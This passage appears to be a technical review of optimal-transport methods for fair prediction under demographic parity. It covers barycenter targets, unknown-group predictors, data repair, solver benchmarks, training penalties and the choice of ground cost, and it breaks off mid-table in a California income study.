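On STUD, the same calculation gives a chance gap of about .12 for a test set of 195 students, yet the paper reports gaps of .04 and .02. A predictor fitted without the test students seems unlikely to do so well. Perhaps the algorithm estimated its ranks from the test students themselves, which doesn't require their grades. In that case, the results measure how well it aligns predictions for people already in its sample, and the alignment would be somewhat worse for new people.

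### A newer test

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison on held-out data. When given everyone's group and set to enforce full parity, its method targets the same predictor as the 2020 algorithm. On the CRIME data with random forests, the method reduced the KS gap from .64 to .11 and raised the squared error from .020 to .037. The paper divides communities by majority race, so its groups differ from those of 2020. With only about 400 communities in the test set, chance alone would produce an average gap of around .09 or more.

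The barycenter theorem predicts the increase in error quite well. For two groups, parity should increase the error by $p(1-p)W_2^2$, where $p$ is one group's share of the population, so the increase should be at most a quarter of the squared distance. The measured $W_2$ distance before alignment was .28, which gives a maximum increase of .020, and the error rose by .017.

On LAW the distance was only about .03, so the predicted increase in error from imposing fairness was negligible. The measured error rose by about 3% with a linear model and stayed at .008 with random forests. In 2020, by contrast, it had risen by 32% with the linear model and 39% with random forests.

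Those older increases in error look too large to come from parity alone. For predictions between 0 and 1, no prediction can move by more than 1, so $W_2^2$ is at most $W_1$, and $W_1$ is at most the KS gap. The gap with random forests was .11, and about 85% of the students were white, so parity alone could have raised the error by at most $0.85\times0.15\times0.11\approx.014$. The actual increase was .018. Imperfect base predictors may account for some of it. Another possible reason is that each model's settings in the 2020 experiments were chosen partly for a low KS gap, from a shortlist that allowed up to 10% more error than the best settings. The newer results are probably a better guide to how much alignment raises error when the groups' predictions are already similar.

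### When the group is unknown

When a new person's group is unknown, the algorithm can guess it from the other features and proceed as before, but wrong guesses cause large errors. In the running example, a member of B with a base prediction of 45 should receive 57. If the algorithm mistakes this person for a member of A, it places them half a standard deviation below A's average and gives them 43.5.

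Generali Lince and colleagues compared this remedy, in linear models, to using the true groups and to a method they designed for unknown groups. The table shows how much of the original KS gap remained. On Adult, a US census dataset, they predicted age, with gender as the group.

| Information at prediction time | Adult | LAW | CRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| True group | 10% | 13% | 17% |
| Guessed group | 88% | 44% | 27% |
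| No group, method designed for this | 17% | 14% | 18% |

The method for unknown groups comes close to parity, but it loses more accuracy. On CRIME it raised the squared error by 90%, compared with 64% when the group was known. The adjustment also took longer to fit, between a third of a second and a minute and a half depending on the dataset, compared with less than a hundredth of a second on every dataset when the group was known.

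The method builds on *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, in which Vincent Divol and Solenne Gaucher work out the best fair predictor for two groups when the predictor cannot see the group. It depends on two numbers for each person. One is the base prediction from the features alone. The other measures how strongly the features point to one group:

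$$\Delta(x)=\frac{P(A\mid x)}{p_A}-\frac{P(B\mid x)}{p_B}.$$

This is positive for people whose features are more typical of A, negative for those whose features are more typical of B, and zero if the features carry no information about the group. People with $\Delta=0$ keep their base prediction. Optimal transport matches the others across the two sides, and each matched pair meets at a common value. If their base predictions are $h_1$ and $h_2$, Generali Lince and colleagues' formula for that value becomes, at full parity,

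$$\frac{|\Delta_2|\,h_1+|\Delta_1|\,h_2}{|\Delta_1|+|\Delta_2|},$$

so the person with the more telling features moves further. Which pairs form depends on the whole population, and there is no explicit formula for it.

If the features reveal the group completely, $\Delta$ is $1/0.8=1.25$ in group A and $-1/0.2=-5$ in group B. A matched pair with base predictions of 60 in A and 45 in B then both receive a fair prediction of 57, as in the running example. Suppose another member of B also has a base prediction of 45, but their features imply only a 36% chance of belonging to B, which makes $\Delta=-1$. If the transport also matched this person with someone from A at 60, both would receive 51.7. Two members of B with the same base prediction can end up more than 5 points apart because one has features less typical of the group.

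Divol and Gaucher prove that some loss of order within groups is unavoidable if the features never reveal anyone's group with certainty. If a predictor satisfied parity and kept the order within both groups, each group's base predictions would be an increasing function of its fair predictions. People with the same features get the same base and fair predictions whichever group they belong to, so the function would be the same for A and B. Parity gives both groups the same distribution of fair predictions, so their base predictions would also have the same distribution, and the base predictor would already satisfy parity. If it doesn't, some people will fall behind members of their own group whom they had outscored, including well-qualified members of the group that parity is supposed to protect.

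*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) instead restricts predictions to a fixed grid of values, which turns parity into a finite list of conditions, one for each grid value and group. The algorithm gives each person a probability for every grid value and draws the prediction at random using those probabilities. It needs an estimate of the regression function and a model of how likely each person is to belong to each group. With these, it can fit the adjustment by processing people one at a time, without their outcomes or groups. A finer grid permits more accurate predictions but adds conditions.

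Parity alone can be achieved without even guessing anyone's group. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) gives a trivial example of a map that ignores the group and leaves both groups with the distribution of the whole population. Random scores would also achieve parity but would carry no information, so the difficulty is equalizing the distributions while keeping the predictions useful.

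### A legal limit on using the group

Even an employer who knows everyone's group may be legally barred from using it. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress introduced the ban in response to "race norming", the US Employment Service's practice of reporting job applicants' test scores as percentiles within their own racial group. Step 5 of the algorithm computes the same kind of percentile. The ban concerns the selection and referral of candidates for jobs and promotions, so it is more directly relevant to an aligned hiring test than to an aligned estimate of market salaries.

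Leaving the group out at prediction time may not remove the objection. Divol and Gaucher point out that the best fair predictor then relies on an estimate of the group, which they describe as an indirect form of disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of their group. The developer also still needs to collect group data, because the model that estimates group membership has to learn from people whose groups are known.

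## How does alignment work on input data, several outputs or during training?

The algorithm of Chzhen and colleagues adjusts one number per person without changing the model. Developers can also use transport to change the data that a model learns from, to align several predictions at once, or to penalize disparity during training. Matching ranks doesn't work for rows of data or sets of predictions, because they have more than one dimension.

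### What is lost beyond one dimension

When a model predicts several outputs, aligning each one separately can leave the groups with different combinations of predictions. *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a college that predicts each applicant's chance of accepting an offer and of completing the degree. To simplify their example, suppose half of group A has chances of 0.7 and 0.7 and the other half 0.3 and 0.3. In group B, half has 0.7 and 0.3 and the other half 0.3 and 0.7. Each prediction already has the same distribution in both groups, so aligning it by rank changes nothing. But a college that requires both chances to exceed 0.5 admits half of group A and nobody from group B.

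Parity must therefore hold for the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of values occurs. Combinations have no natural order. For example, an applicant with 2 years of experience and a test score of 9 ranks neither above nor below one with 8 years and a score of 3. Matching such applicants across groups requires comparing the transport costs of the possible pairings.

Suppose these two applicants make up group A. Group B has one applicant with 4 years of experience and a test score of 6, and another with 6 years and a score of 7. Pairing applicants across groups by experience gives a total squared distance of 33, and pairing them by test score gives 45, so the optimal coupling pairs them by experience. If experience were measured in decades, it would pair them by test score instead. With equal weights, each pair meets at its midpoint, which is 3 years with a score of 7.5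 for one pair and 7 years with a score of 5 for the other. The applicant in B who scored 6 now has 7.5, while the one who scored 7 now has 5. Alignment in several dimensions can thus reverse the order within a group on any single feature, which never happens in one dimension.

It is also harder to guarantee that a transport map exists. Del Barrio and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees a unique optimal map under squared distance if the starting distribution puts no mass on sets of lower dimension, such as lines in a plane. The map is the slope of a convex, or bowl-shaped, function. In one dimension, such a slope never decreases, so ranks stay in order. Real tabular data rarely meet the theorem's condition. For instance, if one of two columns counts whole years of education, all the data points lie on a set of parallel lines, and the optimal coupling may have to split the mass at one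 point among several destinations.

Computing the coupling is the next obstacle, because a linear program has to fill in a table with one entry for every possible pair. The version of the Adult census data used in recent tests has 30,527 men and 14,695 women, or about 449 million pairs. To save time, solvers often use small random batches or add a regularization term that spreads each person's mass over many partners, but both shortcuts bias the result.

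With two groups, the coupling also gives the barycenter, which consists of the weighted averages of the matched pairs. With three or more groups, pairwise matching still works in one dimension, because a person's matches in two other groups have the same rank and therefore match each other. In several dimensions, those two may not match each other, so the groups have to be matched jointly. The size of the exact linear program then grows exponentially with the number of groups. Jason Altschuler and Enric Boix-Adsera proved in 2022 that computing Wasserstein barycenters is NP-hard in general.

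Samples also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Li and colleagues use a bound on the squared W2 distance between a sample and its population. Halving this bound takes about four times as many people for up to three outputs, 32 times as many for ten outputs, and about 18 billion billion times as many for the 128-number descriptions of faces in one of their experiments. This is a worst case, and real outputs usually vary along far fewer directions.

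### Repairing the inputs

A bank that cannot change its classifier, or an agency that wants to publish data others can use without discriminating, can repair the features instead of the predictions. Total repair moves each group's features to the barycenter of the groups' feature distributions. If the groups' joint feature distributions then match, every classifier that uses only these features satisfies parity, whatever outcome it predicts. Feldman and colleagues repaired one column at a time in 2014, and del Barrio and colleagues extended the method to whole rows.

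The guarantee fails if the match is inexact. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the repaired groups, the share of mass that their distributions do not have in common. A classifier's positive rates can differ between the groups by up to $d$. If the disadvantaged group's rate is $a$, the other group's rate is at most $a+d$, so the ratio of the two is at least

$$\frac{a}{a+d}.$$

A common rule of thumb in US discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In the Adult dataset, about 11% of women have the positive outcome, an income above $50,000. If a classifier gives 11% of women a positive prediction, a mismatch of 0.05 can lower the ratio to as little as 0.69. Guaranteeing 0.8 requires a mismatch below 0.03, and the repair must be even more exact when the positive outcome is rarer.

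An exact coupling does not ensure an exact repair. Matching a group with predicted salaries of 40, 50 and 90 (in thousands of dollars) to a group with 50 and 70 meant splitting the middle candidate's mass. Some methods give each person a single repaired value, the average of the points where their mass ends up. With equal weights on the two groups, the repaired salaries are 45, 55 and 80 in the larger group and 46.7 and 73.3 in the smaller. A cutoff of 75 then passes a third of the larger group and nobody in the smaller.

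Del Barrio and colleagues instead replace each person with several weighted copies, one for each partner in the other group. Both groups then have a third of their weight at 45, a sixth at 50, a sixth at 60 and a third at 80. The copies work well for training because most learning algorithms accept weights. To decide on one applicant, a lender has to either draw a copy at random or average the copies and give up exact parity.

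Del Barrio and colleagues also bound the accuracy that total repair costs. Suppose a person's chance of a positive outcome changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between features. According to their theorem, the error rate rises by at most

$$2\sqrt2\,K\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;W_2,$$

where $p$ is one group's share and $W_2$ is the distance between the groups' features. However, the proof applies the best original classifier to the repaired features, and that classifier also uses the person's group. Without the group, the loss can exceed the bound. Suppose two equally large groups have identical features, but everyone in one group repays a loan and nobody in the other does. The distance is zero, so the bound is zero as well. A classifier that knows the group never errs, while one that sees only the features is wrong half the time. The bound therefore covers the loss from moving the features but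 not the loss from hiding the group.

To keep more accuracy, a developer can move everyone only part of the way, but the features may then still reveal everyone's group, as in the example of the two sliding intervals. Del Barrio and colleagues propose random repair, which gives each person the fully repaired features with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leaves their features unchanged. The total variation distance between the two groups' feature distributions is then at most $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.8$, anyone who guesses the group from the features is wrong at least 40% of the time, averaged over the two groups, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

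However, random repair with $\lambda=0.8$ takes 80% of the average squared movement of total repair, while moving everyone 80% of the way takes 64%. Random repair also treats identical people differently by chance. If the running example's predictions were the data, a member of B at 45 would move to 57 with probability 0.8 and otherwise stay at 45.

### How much the solver matters

In *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025) compared two versions of their own solver with four neural-network solvers on five datasets. Their solver starts from a random cloud of points and repeatedly moves each point in the direction that most reduces the weighted sum of squared distances to small batches from the groups. It ran up to 50 times faster than an older solver, which ran out of memory when the barycenter had more than 16,384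 points.

On the Adult dataset, a classifier trained on the original data gave one gender positive predictions at 1.96 times the other's rate. Repairing the data with the new solver lowered this ratio to 1.01 and accuracy from 80.8% to 79.2%. The most accurate alternative had an accuracy of 80.6% but a ratio of 1.46.

The contrast was sharper on CRIME. The new solver reduced the gap between the groups' average predictions from .212 to .000 but raised the squared error from .018 to .037. One neural solver left the error at .018 but barely reduced the gap, to .211. A gap so close to zero suggests that the new solver's repair included the communities used to measure the gap, as may have happened with the students in the 2020 test on STUD.

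The other version of the solver matches people by their outcomes as well as their features. It had the best average rank across the tests, 3.1 compared with 3.4 to 3.6 for the rest. When groups were defined by both gender and race, accuracy on Adult rose from 80.8% to 84.8%. This is surprising because the procedure removes information. Perhaps the repaired features picked up information from the outcomes. A lender could not repair new applicants' data this way, because it does not yet know their outcomes.

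Montesuma (2026), in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters Through Flow Matching*, ran a larger comparison of thirteen solvers on four datasets. The paper's new solver uses flow matching, training a neural network to move each group's points along paths to the barycenter. For each solver, Montesuma repaired the data, trained a logistic regression on them, and measured its accuracy and the ratio of positive rates. The table omits the fourth dataset, on credit defaults, where the ratio was already 0.974 before repair. In COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the positive outcome is not reoffending within two years.

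| Dataset and groups | Ratio before | Ratio, flow matching | Accuracy, flow matching | Range of ratios, all solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.509 | 1.013 | 80.8% → 79.7% | 0.357 to 1.142 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.662 | 1.023 | 69.2% → 67.6% | 0.692 to 1.505 |
| NLSY, gender and race | 0.840 | 1.001 | 83.7% → 82.4% | 0.754 to 1.014 |

An exact repair would bring every ratio to 1 on the repaired sample, so most of the spread probably comes from errors in computing the barycenter or the maps to it. On Adult, one neural solver made the disparity worse, lowering the ratio from 0.509 to 0.357. Using a barycenter method doesn't guarantee less disparity, so anyone who repairs data in many dimensions should check the result.

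Flow matching's average ratio of 1.013 on Adult has a standard deviation of 0.168 across runs, so a single run could easily end at 0.85 or 1.18. A conventional solver that works directly on the sample varied much less, averaging 1.019 with a standard deviation of 0.013, but its accuracy was lower, at 78.8%. On NLSY, the ratio is an average over three groups, each compared with a fourth, so disparities in opposite directions can cancel out. The ratio also measures only the classifier's yes/no decisions, not its scores.

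### Aligning several outputs

For models with several outputs, Le Gouic and colleagues' theorem from 2020 still identifies the barycenter as the best common distribution. Li and colleagues provide a way to approximate it from a sample:

1. For every pair of groups, compute the cheapest coupling of the sampled outputs.
2. For each person, find the average output of their partners in each group, and average these using the groups' shares of the sample as weights. The resulting points form an approximate barycenter.
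3. Compute the cheapest coupling between each group and the approximate barycenter.
4. Assign each sampled person one of the points paired with them, drawn at random with the probabilities in the coupling.
5. For a new person, average the assigned points of sampled members of the same group, with more weight on those whose original outputs were similar.

Four groups require ten couplings, six between pairs of groups and four that link the groups to the approximate barycenter. The weighted sum of squared distances from the groups to the approximate barycenter is at most twice the minimum, so reaching parity on the sample takes at most twice as much squared change as necessary. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the minimum.

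In the college example, all pairs across the two groups are equally far apart, so the optimal coupling is not unique. One coupling moves everyone to (0.7, 0.5) or (0.3, 0.5), and another moves everyone to (0.5, 0.7) or (0.5, 0.3). Both satisfy parity at the same transport cost, so the solver could return either. The choice would surely matter to a college, because the first coupling removes all information about who will complete the degree, and the second removes all information about who will accept an offer.

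Step 4 produces exact parity on the sample, but Step 5 does not ensure it for new people, because averaging pulls their outputs toward the middle, much as single repaired values did in the salary example. Li and colleagues' bound on the remaining disparity has two parts. As the average concentrates on more similar people, one part shrinks and the other grows because the result depends on fewer people.

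Li and colleagues tested the method on photographs of faces, with ten attributes to predict, and on chest X-rays, with five diseases. In both tests, they divided people into four groups by gender and age. They used only 5% of the training data, about 8,000 faces and 11,000 X-rays, because the couplings take a lot of computation. At the same accuracy, their method left less disparity than four other methods, including one that aligns each output separately. This comparison favors their method somewhat, since they measured disparity by the distance to the barycenter, which the method is designed to reduce. But it also did well in a test on customer categories, where they used a competing method's measure of disparity, the difference in how often each group receives each category.

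They also aligned general-purpose descriptions of faces, which consist of hundreds of numbers. Aligning each number separately left the groups visibly apart in plots of the descriptions, while aligning the numbers jointly mixed the groups. Li and colleagues acknowledge that parity across all outputs may be stricter than an application needs. If only the final category matters, equal rates for each category are enough and may reduce accuracy less.

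Users who can tolerate some disparity can move the outputs part of the way to the barycenter. Moving every output halfway leaves a quarter of the original unfairness, measured in squared distance, and adds a quarter of the prediction error that full parity would add. Chzhen and Schreuder proved that this trade-off is optimal for one output, and Li and colleagues extended the result to several.

### A penalty during training

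Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2019 to add a W1 penalty to the training of a classifier. The model can then learn to produce similar distributions of scores without using anyone's group at prediction time. Le (2026), in *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives*, analyzes a version with squared W2. For two groups with $m$ sampled people each, training minimizes

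$$\text{average loss}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^m\big(s^A_{(i)}-s^B_{(i)}\big)^2,$$

where $s^A_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest score in group A and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the computer scores both groups, sorts the scores, pairs them by rank and adjusts the model to narrow the gaps. For the six salaries, the penalty pushes group A's 40 and 50 up and its 90 down, with twice the force on the 90 because its gap is twice as large. Since everyone's score depends on the same model parameters, the scores cannot all move independently.

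A finite penalty reduces disparity but does not remove it. Suppose the loss is squared error and the model can move each group's predictions freely. Balancing the price of parity against the penalty leaves a share

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p)+\lambda/2}$$

of the original gap at every rank. In the running example, $p(1-p)$ is 0.16, so $\lambda=0.32$ halves the gap and adds 5 to the squared error, a quarter of the full price of 20. With $\lambda=3.2$, about 9% of the gap remains and the error rises by 16.5. A developer who wants a different balance has to train the model again, whereas post-processing only needs a different adjustment.

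Sorting complicates training because the slope of the penalty can jump when two people's scores cross and the pairs change. At such a kink, a function has several possible slopes, called subgradients. Le proves that as the samples from both groups grow, the subgradients of the sampled objective come close to those of the population objective at nearby parameters. The points where training on a sample can settle therefore approach points where training on the whole population could settle. The result also covers groups of different sizes, for which the penalty splits people's mass, as in the coupling of three salaries with two.

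The theorem requires scores that change smoothly with the model's parameters and excludes W1, so it does not cover Jiang and colleagues' original penalty or neural networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero. This restriction probably matters, because Le constructs simple examples with a non-smooth cost and model in which the sampled objective keeps developing a false local minimum. Even in the smooth case, the theorem does not establish how large the samples must be, or that the model training settles on is accurate or fair.

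In small batches, the penalty also responds to chance differences between the groups. Suppose both groups' scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so parity already holds. With $m$ people from each group, the average squared W2 distance between the two samples is $1/(3(m+1))$. For ten people per group this is about 0.03, which corresponds to a W2 distance of about 0.17. The penalty then pushes the model to squeeze all scores together to reduce these chance differences, even though there is no disparity to remove.

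### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness, a different criterion, requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had they belonged to another group. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, the May 2026 paper, uses the W2 barycenter for this purpose. A transport map can supply a stand-in for how a person would have turned out in another group, which nobody can observe. In the running example, the map pairs a member of B at 45 with a member of A at 60, and the criterion requires the same prediction for both.

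If every such pair receives equal predictions, the two groups have the same distribution of predictions, which is demographic parity. But parity can hold without equal predictions within pairs. An employer could assign the aligned predictions to group B in reverse order, which preserves parity but gives the member of B at 45 a prediction of 39 and the counterpart in A 57. Counterfactual fairness rules this out, but it relies on the stronger assumption that a person's counterpart shows what that person would have been like in the other group. The optimal coupling pairs people who are close under the ground cost, and this closeness does not by itself justify that assumption.

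## How much does the choice of ground cost matter?

Charpentier and colleagues' first criticism is that transport methods depend on a choice of ground cost. The cost can affect both how each group's predictions move to a given common distribution and which common distribution minimizes the total transport cost. For single-number predictions, almost every plausible cost leads to the same movement, so the criticism applies to the choice of common distribution. When developers transport several features at once, the movement also depends on the cost.

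### One map for all convex costs

Take two people in the same group with base predictions $x<x'$, and two values $y<y'$ in the common distribution. Matching ranks sends $x$ to $y$ and $x'$ to $y'$. Suppose that moving a prediction from $x$ to $y$ costs $h(x-y)$, where $h$ is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upward everywhere. The differences $x-y$ and $x'-y'$ both lie between $x-y'$, the smallest of the four possible differences, and $x'-y$, the largest. The two inner differences have the same sum as the two outer ones. A strictly convex function has a smaller total at two numbers that are close together than at two numbers with the same sum that are further apart, so

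$$h(x-y)+h(x'-y') < h(x-y')+h(x'-y).$$

Uncrossing two crossed pairs therefore always lowers the cost. This holds for the square, for the fourth power, and for a cost that is twice as high for lowering a prediction as for raising it by the same amount. For the six salaries, matching ranks gives a total of 180,000 under the fourth power, while the alternative that leaves the candidate at 50 in place gives 320,000.

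The absolute difference is convex but not strictly convex, which is why the two couplings tied under it. Matching ranks still minimizes the cost. A concave cost can reverse the candidates' order. Under the square root of the distance, the alternative coupling has a cost of 8.9, compared with 10.8 for matching ranks, and it moves the candidate at 40 past the one at 50 to reach 60.

Feng and colleagues extend the argument to costs $C(x,y)$ that depend on more than the difference. Crossing two pairs adds

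$$C(x,y')+C(x',y)-C(x,y)-C(x',y') = -\int_x^{x'}\!\!\int_y^{y'} \frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial u\,\partial v}\,dv\,du,$$

which is positive if the cross-derivative $\partial^2 C/\partial u\,\partial v$ is negative everywhere. In words, raising a new prediction by one point must cost less, or save more, the higher the person's base prediction was. For $h(x-y)$ the cross-derivative is $-h''(x-y)$, so strictly convex costs qualify if their second derivative is positive.

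Some plausible costs fail the condition, such as the squared percentage change in salary, $(y/x-1)^2$, which an employer might care about. Its cross-derivative is negative only where the new salary $y$ is more than half the old salary $x$. Cutting salaries of 100 and 200 to 10 and 20 gives a total cost of 1.62, while cutting them to 20 and 10 gives 1.54. But few alignments would halve anyone's salary, so the choice of cost rarely matters for a fixed common distribution.

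### The common distribution does change

Once everyone moves by rank, finding the best common distribution reduces to choosing one number $q$ at each rank $u$. Feng and colleagues show that it minimizes

$$\sum_s p_s\,C\big(Q_s(u),q\big).$$

Under squared error this gives the weighted average of the groups' quantiles, as in the barycenter theorem. The same average is best under cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities. If $m$ is the weighted average of the groups' probabilities at rank $u$, the sum becomes

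$$-m\log q-(1-m)\log(1-q).$$

Suppose people at the same rank in their groups all receive the score $q$, and let $m$ be the average of their original scores, weighted by group size. The expected log loss has slope $-m/q+(1-m)/(1-q)$ in $q$, which is zero at $q=m$, and expected squared error is also minimized there. If a lender's model predicts repayment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for two borrowers at the same rank in groups that make up 80% and 20% of borrowers, the lender should give both 0.84 under either loss.

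The two losses agree because the mean is the best single prediction for a pool of people under both, and a pool's mean depends only on the means and sizes of its parts. For absolute error, the best prediction is the pool's median, which also depends on how far outcomes spread around the base predictions. In the running example, members of A at one rank have a base prediction of 60, and members of B at the same rank have 45. If the noise around these predictions is normal, the median outcome at this rank is about 58.4 with a standard deviation of 5, 57.5 with 10, and 57.1 with 20. The median usually has no explicit formula because it depends on the whole distribution of the noise.

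Without noise, the cost is the plain absolute distance, and the common distribution is the W1 barycenter. At each rank, the number $q$ minimizes

$$0.8\,|Q_A(u)-q|+0.2\,|Q_B(u)-q|.$$

Each point that $q$ moves from $Q_A(u)$ toward $Q_B(u)$ adds 0.8 to the weighted cost for group A and saves 0.2 for group B, so the best choice is $q=Q_A(u)$. The same holds at every rank, so the W1 barycenter of two groups of unequal size is the larger group's distribution. Nobody in A moves, and a member of B at 45 moves to 60 rather than 57.

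This target changes predictions by 2.0 points on average over the population, compared with 3.2 for the W2 barycenter, so with a cutoff drawn at random between 0 and 100, it would change about 2.0% of decisions instead of 3.2%. But its mean squared change is larger, at 25 rather than 20. The overall mean also rises from 48 to 50, so an employer who used the W1 target to set salaries would pay more in total.

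The W1 target is unstable when the groups are about the same size. Everyone at the example rank receives 60 if group A makes up 51% of the population, but 45 if it makes up 49%. Under squared error, the same change in shares moves the prediction only from 52.65 to 52.35. At exactly 50% each, any number between the two groups' quantiles minimizes the W1 cost.

Other losses can favor the smaller group's distribution. Pinball loss penalizes errors in one direction more than the other, so the best prediction is a chosen quantile of the outcome. A lender that wants a cautious estimate might predict the 10th percentile. Without noise, 20% of people at the example rank have an outcome of 45 and 80% have 60, so the 10th percentile of the pool is 45. The common target is then the lower of the two groups' quantiles at every rank.

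These differences are large for one pair of people. But for any cost that is zero when a prediction doesn't change and grows with the distance moved in either direction, the best $q$ lies between the groups' quantiles. The choice among such costs can therefore change a prediction by at most the gap between the groups at that rank.

### Salaries or their logarithms

The units of the prediction also affect the target. Suppose two equally large groups have predicted salaries of $20,000 and $80,000 at the same rank. Under squared error, the common prediction is their average, $50,000. If the model predicts the logarithm of salary instead, the same method gives $40,000, because doubling $20,000 and halving $80,000 are equal distances on a logarithmic scale.

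Taking logarithms leaves everyone's rank unchanged, so the map to any given target stays the same. But averaging logarithms lowers the total for the two people from $100,000 to $80,000. Converted back to dollars, an average of log salaries is never more than the average salary, and it is less whenever the groups differ. Aligning groups on the log scale therefore lowers total predicted pay, while aligning salaries directly preserves it.

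Charpentier and colleagues cite invariance under monotone transformations of the score as an advantage of quantile constraints. Demographic parity has the same property, since two groups have the same distribution of salaries exactly when they have the same distribution of log salaries. The difference between $50,000 and $40,000 comes from choosing the most accurate predictor among those that satisfy parity. Requiring only equal medians doesn't determine which median the groups should share either.

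Using logarithms inside a model does not always change the target. A Poisson model for counts, for example, usually predicts the logarithm of the expected count. If $\eta_s$ is that logarithm in group $s$ at some rank, the common value $\eta$ under the Poisson loss satisfies

$$e^\eta=\sum_s p_s\,e^{\eta_s}.$$

Expected counts of 1 and 4 in two equally large groups thus both become 2.5, whereas averaging the logarithms would give 2. Feng and colleagues prove the same result for a broad family of models fitted by likelihood. They apply the Poisson version to the number of daily activities for which older Americans depend on others. The target depends on the scale on which the loss measures errors, and changing only the scale of the model's predictions has no effect.

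The choice of ground cost matters more when the disparity between groups is larger. If two equally large groups have predicted salaries of $50,000 and $60,000, averaging the salaries gives a target of $55,000, while averaging their logarithms gives about $54,800, which is less than half a percent lower. When one salary is four times the other, the logarithmic target is 20% lower.

### Does the loss already fix the cost?

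A defender of transport methods could reply that the ground cost in regression isn't a free choice, because it follows from the loss already chosen to train the model. The cost of moving a base prediction is the expected loss that results. For example, the barycenter theorem uses squared distance because it measures accuracy by squared error.

The reply holds for squared error and cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues point out that squared error needs only a base predictor equal to the average outcome. The general theory for other losses assumes that everyone with the same base prediction has the same distribution of outcomes. That assumption fails if one group's incomes are more volatile than the other's at the same predicted income.

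For pinball loss and Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the loss alone does not identify the cost. Many outcome distributions share a median, and each implies a different cost of moving away from it. Their method fits a single curve to the outcomes of people pooled by rank, and it needs no formula for the cost because the outcomes already contain the noise. The reply should therefore be that the loss and the data together determine the target.

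Feng and colleagues tested this approach on the CRIME data by predicting the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of violent crime for communities in four racial categories. They compared it with a 2022 method by Liu and colleagues, which finds the fair predictor closest to the base predictor in squared distance even though the task uses pinball loss. Over 100 random splits, fitting the pinball loss directly gave a lower loss while keeping the KS gap low. However, the newer method also estimates a single curve for everyone, while the older one estimates a curve for each group, which is less stable for small groups. The lower loss could therefore come from using the right cost, from pooling the data, or from both.

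The loss measures accuracy against recorded outcomes, but people often want parity because they distrust those outcomes. If the market underpays group B, a common prediction of 57 still best fits what the market pays people at that rank. An employer who wants to undo the underpayment may have good reason to prefer 60, which leaves A's salaries alone and raises B's to match. That choice depends on judging which group's distribution is closer to what it should be, which the loss doesn't measure.

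### How to measure the disparity that remains

Even when the loss determines the ground cost, a developer who allows some disparity must still choose a distance for measuring it. Wang and colleagues derive the best predictor under squared error when the distance between the two groups' prediction distributions may be at most $\epsilon$. At each rank, the solution keeps the weighted average of the two groups' quantiles and narrows the gap between them. The choice of distance determines how the narrowing is spread across the ranks.

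Suppose the gap between group A and group B is 2 points in the lowest quarter of ranks, 4 in the next, 6 in the third and 10 in the highest. The W1 distance is 5.5, W2 is about 6.2 and W-infinity is 10. The table shows what happens when the developer requires the distance to be halved in each case. The last row assumes that A is 80% of the population.

| | Original gap | W1 halved | W2 halved | W-infinity halved |
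|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second quarter | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Third quarter | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Highest quarter | 10 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Increase in squared error | 0 | 1.24 | 1.56 | 1.04 |

Under W1, every gap shrinks by the same amount, here 3 points, and gaps smaller than that disappear (soft-thresholding). A point of reduction lowers W1 equally at every rank, while squared error rises faster the further a gap has already moved, so spreading the reduction evenly minimizes the error. Under W2, all gaps shrink by the same proportion. Under W-infinity, gaps above the tolerance are reduced to it (clipping), and the rest stay the same.

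The three rules favor different people. If a landlord rejects applicants with low scores, W1 is attractive because it removes the gap in the lowest quarter. But it leaves a gap of 7 points at the top, where the other two leave 5. Clipping does nothing for the lower half of either group. It raises the error least in this example, partly because it leaves an average gap of 4 points, compared with 2.75 under the other two rules. When the tolerance is zero, all three rules reach full parity, which raises the squared error by 6.24.

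None of the three reverses the order of two people in the same group. As the rank rises, the new gap changes in the same direction as the old gap, by the same amount or less, so both groups' quantiles still never decrease.

For the running example's normal distributions, the gap at $z$ standard deviations is $10+5z$, which grows without limit in the tails. W-infinity is therefore infinite, so "half the original distance" is undefined. A developer can still clip the gap at a chosen number of points. For example, a tolerance of 10 would leave nearly all of the lower half of each group unchanged and change everyone in the upper half.

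Wang and colleagues compared the rules in simulations with 2,000 people, 50 repetitions and random forests as base predictors. In the first design the groups differed at most ranks, and in the second they differed further in the upper tail. With the tolerance set to half the original distance, the mean squared test errors were 1.56 for W1, 1.55 for W2 and 1.39 for W-infinity in the first design, and 1.72, 1.75 and 1.42 in the second. In a typical run of the second design, the clipping used for W-infinity left about 62% of ranks unchanged. Allowing half of the maximum gap is a looser requirement than allowing half of an average gap, so the lower error for W-infinity is not evidence that it is a better rule.

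### The California income study

Wang and colleagues also applied W1 and W2 tolerances to census data on 207,019 California adults with positive incomes in 2018. They trained a gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the logarithm of income plus one dollar from nine features, including occupation, education and hours worked. Race was not a feature, but the adjustment used it to compare White with non-White adults.

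| | W1 | W2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between groups before adjustment | .187 | .190 |
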